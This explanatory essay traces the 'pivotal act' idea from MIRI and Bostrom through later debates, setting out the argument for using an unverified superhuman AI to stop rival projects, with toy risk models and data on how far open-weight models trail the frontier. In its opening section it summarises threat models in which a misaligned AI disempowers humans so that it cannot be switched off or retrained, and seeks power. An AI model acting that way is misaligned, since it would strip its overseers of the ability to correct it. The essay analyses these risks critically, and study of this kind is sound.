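# Pivotal-act plans and the pressure to deploy unverified superhuman AI

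## What is a pivotal act, and where did the idea come from?

A pivotal act is a deliberate action, usually performed with powerful artificial intelligence, that prevents others from building AI that would destroy the world, or that greatly raises the chance of a good outcome in some other way. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he helped found in 2000. In its best-known form, the idea is that whoever first builds a capable enough system should quickly use it to stop all the other projects, because one of them will otherwise build something lethal. A system that capable would be dangerous too, and nobody has a method for establishing that it is safe, so the plan pushes its developer to use it unverified.

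### Alignment, and why one system might be enough

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this working definition in discussing the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. A misaligned system pursues something else, though not necessarily because of malice or a breakdown. Developers train modern systems with examples and rewards instead of writing out their goals line by line, so they can observe how a system behaves in tests but have to infer what it would do elsewhere.

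Designers can have bad intentions even if their AI is aligned in this sense. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the problem as a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might take over the world, while an aligned one might give its owners the power to do so.

A misaligned system that is weaker than its makers can do damage, but people survive the damage, find the fault and fix it. The worry about extinction concerns superhuman systems, which clearly outperform the best humans at the tasks that matter. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives two reasons to expect conflict with such a system. Many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, so humans lose whatever the system gains. Humans would also try to switch off or retrain a misaligned system, which gives it a reason to disempower them first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more generally, in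 his instrumental convergence thesis, that more resources, more intelligence and continued operation help with almost any final goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek them.

How a powerful system would become more powerful than everyone else combined is more contested. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that it could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) lays out this argument as a series of propositions in order to attack it. The argument centres on the equation dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the resistance to improvement. Suppose the system contributes to its own improvement, so that O = αI + β, where β is the work of outside researchers. If R stays constant, intelligence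 grows exponentially.

Benthall replies by letting R grow too, perhaps because the easy improvements come first. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows roughly linearly and there is no explosion. He adds that a system which predicts the world from data can improve by computing more accurately, computing faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. A program that only rewrites itself soon runs out of room to improve, because accuracy has a ceiling, speed depends on hardware, better starting assumptions require evidence, and data comes from outside.

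That seems right about an isolated program, but it applies much less to an AI company, which can buy chips and run experiments. Benthall concedes that his point about recalcitrance is not decisive. The danger also does not strictly depend on an intelligence explosion, because a system could become stronger than its overseers over ten years, though they would have more warning.

Yudkowsky mainly emphasizes the lack of a second chance. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people solve hard technical problems by failing repeatedly and learning from the failures, but that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system would leave nobody to learn. He calls the first use of a system able to cause irreversible catastrophe the "first critical try". Experiments on weaker systems can inform that try but cannot replace it.

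### What counts as pivotal

*Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the standard definition. A pivotal act is an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year horizon excludes actions that help for now but leave the larger contest unchanged. Yudkowsky usually compares a pivotal act to upsetting the board in a board game, so that the best strategy afterward differs drastically from the best strategy before.

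Yudkowsky marks the term as "guarded", meaning that people should not stretch it, because they can have an incentive to do so. For example, a funder might offer grants for AI safety. Making something smarter than yourself safe is very hard, and an applicant who tries may never finish. A paper on driverless lorries and unemployment is much more likely to get finished, so the applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an arms race in AI. No step in this argument is absurd, but it lets the applicant count a paper about lorry drivers as saving the world. To judge whether an act is pivotal, Yudkowsky asks whether it produces something that would otherwise not exist at all or is one of many inputs into a large pool.

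His most detailed example passes that test. An AI limited to specific tasks scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them more than eight hundred years of working time in one calendar month. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be rushing to keep up with rivals. Another example is preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising, even temporarily.

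His list of events that are not pivotal includes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both would be achievements, but neither would stop the next laboratory from building something deadly.

Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to illustrate how large a difference an act must make to be pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. He gives no exact threshold between the two and acknowledges some borderline cases, such as a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

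Delaying AI is pivotal only if someone can extend the delay for as long as necessary, or already has a plan that the extra years would be enough to complete. Bombing every chip factory on Earth, for example, would be an enormous event, but the factories would be rebuilt within a generation, and by then better algorithms might make old chips sufficient.

Until late 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered disasters, including the destruction of the world by AI. This caused confusion because destroying the world is probably far easier than saving it, so anyone who asked for the easiest pivotal act could get a technically correct but useless answer. With Yudkowsky's agreement, his colleague Rob Bensinger revised the entry that November. "Pivotal act" now refers only to good events, "existential catastrophe" to bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" to both.

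### The broad meaning and the common one

Even after that repair, people use the term in two ways. Broadly, it means any act that greatly improves the odds. This includes the fifty uploaded researchers, who interfere with nobody. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the broad sense when discussing AI systems that only predict and do not pursue goals of their own. Its list of possible pivotal acts starts with having such a model write safety research. The list also includes using the model for early warning. If it forecast ruin after the release of an AGI, developers could probably trust the forecast and might hold the release back, though they could not trust a forecast that the world will look fine. It is doubtful that safety research passes Yudkowsky's own test, because it normally goes into the kind of shared pool he wanted to exclude. A model would have to produce an extraordinary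 amount of it to pass.

*AGI Ruin* uses the narrower, more common meaning, in which a pivotal act is something that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". Such an act is done to other people, most of whom will not have agreed to it. Nearly all the controversy is about this version. The pressure to deploy also comes from this version, because an act meant to stop rivals has to happen before they build their AGI.

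### How a forecast became a plan

The idea predates the term "pivotal act". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He observed that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to keep others from catching up. He noted that a singleton could end arms races, but that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation with no neighbour left to intervene, and that creating one by force while others still held significant power would carry its own risks.

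In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough, in the words Benthall quotes, "to achieve complete world domination". The book already contains the central step of the later pivotal-act plan, in a passage quoted in Wu's (2022) student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, about a front-runner with the chance "to parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects". Wu doubts that a lead converts into control so easily. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb exploded in 1945, but the United States did not rule the world even when it was the only nuclear power. Rivals need only enough strength to resist, which takes less time to acquire than enough strength to dominate. This is a fair point about weapons that people had to design and build,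 but it is weaker if the new technology can do the designing.

Bostrom had described what a leader could do, and MIRI made it a condition of success. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody yet knows what the best future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period in which to work it out. That requires ending the "acute risk period", when some actor could soon build AI that destroys the world. Ending it would take some new technology, and the most likely way to get that technology soon enough is to have AGI carry out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks. The world therefore needs a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities those tasks require, since each additional capability is one more thing to align.

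MIRI wanted the developer to be a project with strong secrecy, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. The project's engineers would have to be able to explain what every part of the system was computing and why the whole was safe. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan to build and launch such a machine. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger's follow-up, explained that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI and that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. Other readers had misread "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned", and thought developers were meant to do the least alignment work they could get away with and then deploy. Bensinger answered that developers should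 make alignment their top priority and also keep the system's capabilities to a minimum, and that a good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turned out much smarter than intended. He added that "trustworthy command" meant, in part, that managers without technical training would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abandon the project. In 2017, then, the idea included a strong presumption against using a system that its makers did not understand.

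That presumption became harder to hold as MIRI lost confidence that anyone would reach such an understanding in time. In late 2021 it organised a long series of written debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) is the last of the debate logs. Around this time, Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act became melting all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He also conceded that, even if someone solved alignment, he could not see the owners of the leading laboratories, or the governments above them, knowingly going along with any such act.

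*AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, gives the whole argument in its starkest form. Yudkowsky writes that deciding not to build AGI is no solution, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leader gains the capability to destroy the world, he writes, five other actors will have it. He argues that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act. He also holds that there are no "weak" pivotal acts, meaning acts strong enough to stop all dangerous projects but within reach of a passively safe AI, an AI too weak to do great harm whatever it was trying to do.

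He uses "burn all GPUs" as an example again here, but does not advocate it. He thinks swarms of tiny machines hunting for chips across the whole planet would be needlessly hard to align, and he calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would need. Every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of respectable discussion, so he picked one he could honestly disown. As a result, readers never learn which act he does have in mind and cannot check his claim about the power it would require.

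In mid-2023, MIRI began shifting its effort from technical research towards policy and public communication, to seek an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had grown more pessimistic about a technical solution arriving in time, and had found policymakers and the public more receptive to warnings of extinction than expected.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) shows how far the organisation that did most to develop the idea of the pivotal act has moved away from it. Among the courses it compares is a US national project that races ahead, turns its lead into a decisive advantage and establishes unilateral control over AI everywhere, which is close to a pivotal act with a government behind it. Barnett and Scher call this unacceptably dangerous and rate its risks of losing control of the AI, starting a war and locking in a bad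 political order as high. They prefer building an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then halting that work. They rate the halt's risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low, and its risk of a bad lock-in as middling. These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements.

MIRI's new position builds on an exception in the old argument. Yudkowsky had written that restraint by the powerful actors only delays the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stop completely across the whole Earth. In 2022 this exception read like a dismissal, but a worldwide halt is now roughly what MIRI asks for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that MIRI staff drafted for this purpose. In May 2026, MIRI (2026)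 repeated that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it.

The older idea persists, although MIRI no longer supports it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state with superintelligence could forcibly stop all other AI programmes. That state would promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits, and a nonproliferation regime would follow.

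### The argument in four premises

Without the nanotechnology and the board games, the case for acting comes to this:

1. Others will build AI capable of destroying the world, and they will do so soon after the first developer could.
2. Only a superhuman system can stop them.
3. Nobody can fully check that system before using it.
4. Not acting is worse.

Therefore the first capable developer should use the system, unverified, to stop everyone else.

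Under the first premise, safety work has to be done between the time the first developer reaches the necessary capability and the time a less careful rival does. The second rules out milder options, such as a treaty, a weak pivotal act, or what the researcher Andrew Critch calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the same change in many steps. Under the third, no available test is good enough for the stakes, so waiting until the system has passed every test would not establish that it is safe.

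The fourth premise compares the chance of catastrophe if the developer uses the system with the default risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if the developer refrains and takes the best alternative instead. By this argument, the developer should use the system whenever the first probability is lower than the second, even if both are very high. If the comparison is with doing nothing rather than with the best alternative, the default risk looks higher than it should, and almost any gamble can seem justified.

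Yudkowsky defends the first three premises in *AGI Ruin* but does not draw the conclusion. He asks for justified confidence that the system will not kill everyone, and he thinks developers are not on course to have it. In his view, an unverified system would very probably cause the catastrophe sooner. A developer could still draw the conclusion if it shared his fear of its rivals but was more hopeful than he is about its own system. MIRI still holds that the danger is near and that nobody can vouch for a superhuman system, but it now looks to governments to avert the danger, which means giving up the second premise.

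## Why would the first capable developer have so little time?

The argument's first premise is that the first capable developer faces a deadline. Yudkowsky defends it in point 4 of *AGI Ruin* by arguing that as chips and algorithms spread, developers need less money and computing power each year to get the same result. Suppose the cost of building a system able to destroy the world falls by two thirds every year. If the first developer pays $9 billion, one that tries two years later pays $1 billion, which many more organisations can afford.

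The level of ability needed to destroy the world is fixed, so a rival can reach it even while falling further behind the leader. A growing lead therefore does not protect anyone by itself.

If the strongest developers all agree not to build superhuman AI, the cost of building it still falls while they wait. Eventually a weaker developer outside the agreement can afford to build it with a much smaller share of the world's computing power. This is why Yudkowsky holds that restraint by the strongest developers only delays the deadline.

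Besides his figure of five more actors having this capability within two years, he imagines a rival destroying the world only six months after the leader becomes able to. He also imagines the leader stopping Facebook's AI researchers, but an open-source group destroying the world a year later. He does not derive any of these numbers.

### How the risk adds up

A toy model can illustrate the risk from five rivals. Suppose the number of capable rivals grows steadily over two years, from zero when the first developer succeeds to Yudkowsky's figure of five. Everything else in the model is illustrative. There are 2.5 rivals on average, so over the two years they accumulate 5 actor-years. If each has a 10% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. (This treats the 10% as a steady rate; compounding it in whole years gives 1 − 0.9^5,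 or 41%.) If rivals arrive half as fast, they accumulate 2.5 actor-years and the risk is about 22%.

More generally, if *a* rivals arrive per year and each carries a yearly risk *h*, the total risk after *T* years is 1 − e^(−haT²/2). Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Actor-years | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (2.5 new rivals a year, 10% yearly risk, two years) | 5 | 39% |
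| Rivals arrive half as fast | 2.5 | 22% |
| Rivals arrive twice as fast | 10 | 63% |
| One year instead of two | 1.25 | 12% |
| Four years instead of two | 20 | 86% |
| 1% yearly risk per rival | 5 | 5% |
| 50% yearly risk per rival | 5 | 92% |

Doubling the time has a larger effect than doubling any other factor, because a longer period contains more years and also more rivals in each year. This is the main mathematical reason for the pressure to act early.

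People disagree most about the yearly risk per rival, though. This is the chance that a rival able to run a dangerous system will run it in a given year and that the system will prove lethal. Yudkowsky would put it far above 10%, since he thinks a powerful system built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who put it at 1% would get a total of 5% and might not see an emergency. Because the total risk grows with the square of time, this disagreement has a little less effect on how long the developer has. At a 10% yearly risk, the total reaches even odds after about 28 months. A yearly rate ten times higher shortens that to about nine months, roughly a third as long.

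The model also treats the rivals' risks as independent, which they probably are not. Developers read the same papers and copy each other's methods, so if the standard way of training a superhuman system is lethal, it is likely to be lethal for all of them. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 20% for everyone or zero for everyone. The average is still 10%, but the total risk falls from 39% to about 32%. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that everybody's method is lethal on first use and a 90% chance that nobody's is. The total then stays at 10% however many rivals there are, because the first system to run either kills everyone or shows that the others are safe too. But the first developer probably uses the same method, so running its own system first would carry the same 10% risk.

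Competition could instead raise the total. Suppose a crowded field makes everyone hurry, so that each rival's yearly risk is four percentage points for every capable rival. Each rival's risk then climbs from zero to 20% over the two years. It still averages 10%, but the total comes to about 49%.

### How far behind the followers are

Nobody can directly measure how much time the first developer would have, because nobody has built a system that could destroy the world. The closest evidence is how far other developers trail the leaders on ordinary tests of ability.

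Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. The flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 130 days behind.

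Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, came closer. When Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, the model was level with one that the US company Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had come out two days earlier and was 177 days behind.

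Other measures give longer lags, even for the same model. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a US model from six months earlier on an index by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also finds that this length is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, the gap would close.

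The longer estimates may be more reliable. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so public benchmarks may make followers look closer than they are.

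The gap between countries is similar in length. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the gap may reach nine months as the United States restricts chip exports and American companies crack down on copying of their models.

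Judging by these numbers, Yudkowsky's estimate of five rivals in two years seems, if anything, too low. OpenAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Amazon and the Chinese company Z.ai have each released a model that trails the best by about seven months or less on at least one measure.

The comparison may understate the first developer's lead, for two reasons. First, Raschka compares public releases, and he notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that had just built something world-changing might well keep it private, so its real lead would be longer than its public one. Second, followers catch up partly by learning from the leaders' products, which they could not do with a system that nobody outside the company could use. The first developer might therefore have a year or more rather than three months, but a lead of many years is harder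 to infer from these figures.

### How quickly a dangerous ability spreads

Average scores matter less to this argument than particular dangerous abilities, and hacking is the best current example. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That is somewhat more than their general lag, but still short.

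Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how little a follower's own caution can limit a new model's capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that its open release would not extend what freely available models can do. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The precaution removed less than a fifth of the gain over Kimi K3, and Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek. Neither company can recall its model once people have downloaded it.

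The ability is also cheap to use. An October 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, describes Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 turning security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The cost was roughly $1,000 per release.

Publishing weights can also add many rivals at once, whereas the toy model added them one by one. Suppose the leader is alone for six months, and then someone publishes a model that makes twenty organisations dangerous on the same day. Over the remaining 18 months they accumulate 30 actor-years, and even a yearly risk of 2% each gives a total risk of 45%. This somewhat overstates the risk of accidents, because twenty copies of one system share the same flaws, but the operators would still differ in what they asked the system to do and which safeguards they removed.

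### What happens when AI does the research

All these lags come from a period when people did most AI research work. That is changing quickly, which could help or hurt the first developer.

The best evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). That estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible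 that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic, at least, believes a description of its work could help its rivals catch up.

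The report had a large effect on forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, had estimated a chance of under 4%, even in its most aggressive model, that progress by November would be as fast as METR's figures implied. In response to the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the humans than have the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

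They reached the first forecast in several ways. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgement gives the middle or second half of 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, since several rely on data from one company.

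Others interpret the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's opponents in the 2021 debates, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people remain sceptical of the whole scenario.

Faster research could lengthen a lead and still leave less time to react. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to imply that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and then moves at that speed while its rival continues at the old speed. A year later the leader has made about 20 months' worth of progress and the rival 12, so the lead has grown to about 14 months. If the leader reaches the dangerous level then, it has about 14 months before its rival does too. But if the rival also speeds up,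 because it has automated its own research or uses the leader's published models, it covers the original six-month gap in three and a half months.

Either way, people have less time to react. Parliaments and diplomats work no faster than before, while each calendar year now brings 20 months of progress. AI could speed up safety research too, and companies are counting on this. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) does not think this speedup would bring developers within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system.

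Theft could also wipe out a lead built by faster research. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the weights, if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China starts about six months behind and is only two months behind after stealing a model. Self-improvement therefore looks likely to widen a developer's lead if the developer can keep its secrets. METR's redactions suggest that secrecy is a serious worry even for a company that is trying to maintain it.

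### Could policy lengthen the window?

One objection is that governments and companies can change how quickly rivals catch up by changing who can buy chips, who publishes model weights and how well companies guard their secrets.

Rivals' dependence on the leaders supports the objection. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that we should ask how large the gap would be if US developers slowed down. They attribute the abilities of Chinese models partly to domestic chips, talent and data, and partly to US sources, including smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and looks comparatively fixable. *America First* likewise argues that Kimi K3 borrowed something from US models, so slowing US laboratories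 would probably slow open models elsewhere, though it grants that Chinese laboratories have pioneered important techniques.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and 60% of its progress comes from borrowing. Without borrowing, it would need 15 months to reach the leader's current level. A pause by the leader would not stop the borrowing, because the follower could keep learning from the leader's best model for as long as it was on the market. The follower would have to rely on its own pace only once the two were level. To get the 15 months, the leader would have to keep its strongest system away from customers and thieves.

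The American lead in chips leaves more time than the lead in research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over the research, a developer with more chips can run more AI workers and more experiments at once. On this view, the United States could slow down somewhat and lose little. Parrack considers ways this could fail, for instance if China pooled its chips and American companies did not, or if export controls broke down. More chips also may not keep a developer far ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, yet companies in that position have stayed within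 months of the frontier by using their chips more efficiently.

The US government has not decided how hard to press this advantage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) says US controls could move toward a transactional approach to China or toward robust enforcement on chips and computing power, and predicts something in between.

The objection is right that policy helps set the window, but one country can gain only limited time this way. In the toy model, halving the rate at which rivals arrive moves the point of even odds from 28 months to about 40. The extra year is useful, and Abu Baker may well be right that the United States could slow down for a month without losing its lead. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. Only an agreement among the rivals could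 plausibly provide that much time.

Defenders of pivotal acts also reply that it matters which project gets slowed. In the comments on one of Critch's posts about pivotal processes, one participant distinguished between making a project less likely to cause a disaster and making a disaster less likely to happen at all. When US regulators held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Similarly, extra hurdles for the most careful AI project might make that project safer while letting a careless one reach powerful AI first. The commenter expected careful projects to be slower already, and thought a project that had lost more time might cut corners on safety to catch up.

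This is a good argument against rules that bind only careful developers, but a much weaker one against export controls or protection from theft, which slow the followers. The commenter favoured sane, non-adversarial ways to slow the whole field before anyone could build AGI, and objected to unnecessary delay only once a careful project was building and aligning its system. Even then, the commenter did not want the project to rush into a half-baked plan that would itself destroy the world.

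## Why would stopping everyone else take a superhuman system?

A short window would be less of a problem if the first developer could use a weak, harmless AI to stop the other projects. In points 5 to 8 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no such AI could do this.

In point 5, Yudkowsky responds to people who suggest using AI only for some particular task that seems safe. He argues that such a task often takes far more powerful thinking than it appears to, so the system doing it would not be safe. More often, he says, doing the task would not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He compares this to building a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop the rival either.

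According to point 6, a useful system has to carry out one very large task that stops everyone else. Yudkowsky also judges alignment research by this standard. When someone proposes a method, he asks how it would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding methods immediately fail this test because they work only for systems too weak to do the task.

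In point 7, he claims there are no weak pivotal acts. His example of a weak act is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He expects this would be "cool" but would not stop anyone from building a lethal AI.

According to point 8, a developer could not build a system that is very powerful at one task and harmless at everything else, because the best methods for solving one problem also solve similar problems. For example, any system that drives red cars well can also drive blue ones. At most, a developer can try to make it refuse to drive blue cars. Similarly, a system that could disable rivals' computers would have abilities it could use against its owners, and whether it refrained would depend on its alignment.

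### The dilemma behind point 7

Suppose that some act would stop every dangerous AI project. Either people could carry it out without advanced AI, or they could not.

- If they could, they have no reason to wait for AI and should do it now.
- If they could not, they need a system to work out something that they were not even close to working out themselves. They do not understand the thinking they depend on, and a system capable of it is no longer safe merely because it is weak.

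A weak pivotal act would have to be too hard for people but easy enough for an AI that could not hurt them. Yudkowsky sees no reason why any act should meet both conditions. The first of his 2021 debates with Ngo started from a similar point. Yudkowsky said that if the act did not require superintelligence, people could do it immediately, and that he knew of no such act.

Governments already have the physical means to close large data centres, but Yudkowsky still counts this as something people cannot do, because the actors who would have to be stopped do not want to stop and are about as capable as anyone trying to make them. An AI that stopped them would therefore have to be able to defeat capable people. Its developer is no more capable than the rivals, so it could probably defeat its developer too. This seems a stronger reason to expect danger than the fact that people would not understand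 the plan.

Even some critics of pivotal acts accept point 7. Andrew Critch quotes it in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and says he believes it is correct. But it is hard to prove that no weak pivotal act exists. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that people have looked and found none, though not many people have looked. He also holds that every known pivotal act is outside the range of respectable discussion, which would discourage people from publishing candidates.

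The dilemma also overlooks acts that people may understand completely but lack the labour to perform. Inspecting every large computing site in the world, for instance, might take more skilled inspectors than exist. An AI could supply the extra labour without thinking of anything its users could not follow. Yudkowsky could reply that rivals can buy the same labour and use it to hide. That reply is good if one laboratory is trying to stop another, but weaker if a government with legal authority does the inspecting.

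Another gap is that political conditions can change. An act that is impossible today because no government wants it may become possible once AI has frightened enough governments. The act would then depend on AI for evidence of danger, but it still wouldn't require superhuman thinking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano lists convincing demonstrations of the risk among the ways aligned AI could help. He also disputes the second half of the dilemma, arguing that people can often check a plan they could not have invented.

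The dilemma is therefore convincing for a lone developer who faces unwilling rivals of equal strength, but much less so for governments, which can change their minds.

### What the candidate acts would require

Most discussion of pivotal acts involves the same few candidates. Yudkowsky's usual example is disabling the world's computing hardware. His Arbital entry also lists emulating human brains to speed up research, and enhancing human intelligence. The most political candidate is worldwide monitoring and enforcement. In the 2021 debate, Ngo also suggested having AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can.

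| Act | Ability it needs | What it would leave undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disabling computing hardware | Superhuman engineering that works reliably in the open world | Alignment remains unsolved, people still know the algorithms, and manufacturers can build new chips |
| Emulating human brains to speed up research | Superhuman neuroscience and engineering | The copies do not stop anyone by themselves, and may fail to solve alignment |
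| Enhancing human intelligence | Biology well beyond today's, enough to lift the best minds far above the present best | Rivals keep working in the meantime, and the enhanced people still have to solve alignment |
| Monitoring and enforcement worldwide | Perhaps only human institutions if the great powers agree, but superhuman ability if one developer has to impose it | Better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware that a violator needs |
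| Having AI solve alignment | Superhuman AI research and, in Yudkowsky's view, detailed models of human psychology | Careless rivals may ignore the solution |

Yudkowsky ranks pivotal acts partly by how dangerous the necessary thinking is. He would rather use a superintelligence for a bounded engineering task than ask it to solve alignment. A system that can solve alignment has to write AI code and understand people in great detail, and he considers both more dangerous for a system to think about than engineering. If a developer could align a system well enough to solve alignment, he argues, it would make more sense to do an easier pivotal act first. Ngo called this a crux, meaning a point that his wider disagreement with Yudkowsky depended on.

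Emulation and enhancement make people more capable without interfering with rivals, so their value depends on speed. The fifty emulated researchers in Yudkowsky's example would do more than 40,000 person-years of work in a month. In the toy model of accumulating rivals, the risk is under 0.1% during the first month but 86% over four years. A programme to enhance human intelligence could easily take longer than that, so some supporters of enhancement want a worldwide halt first, to give it time to work. The halt would then serve the purpose of the pivotal act. The size of the improvement also matters. Arbital rates a widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 as only a borderline case.

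Monitoring and enforcement is the hardest candidate to fit into Yudkowsky's argument, because it may not need superhuman thinking. When he and Yudkowsky later discussed it, Ngo, who worked on AI governance, pointed out that limits on computing power had seemed much less promising before modern AI, when new algorithms appeared to matter far more. He expected more options to appear as people learned how AI development works. He also imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that anyone would be able to build a nuclear weapon in the back yard thirty years after the first ones. Ngo admitted that he could not have refuted this at the time.

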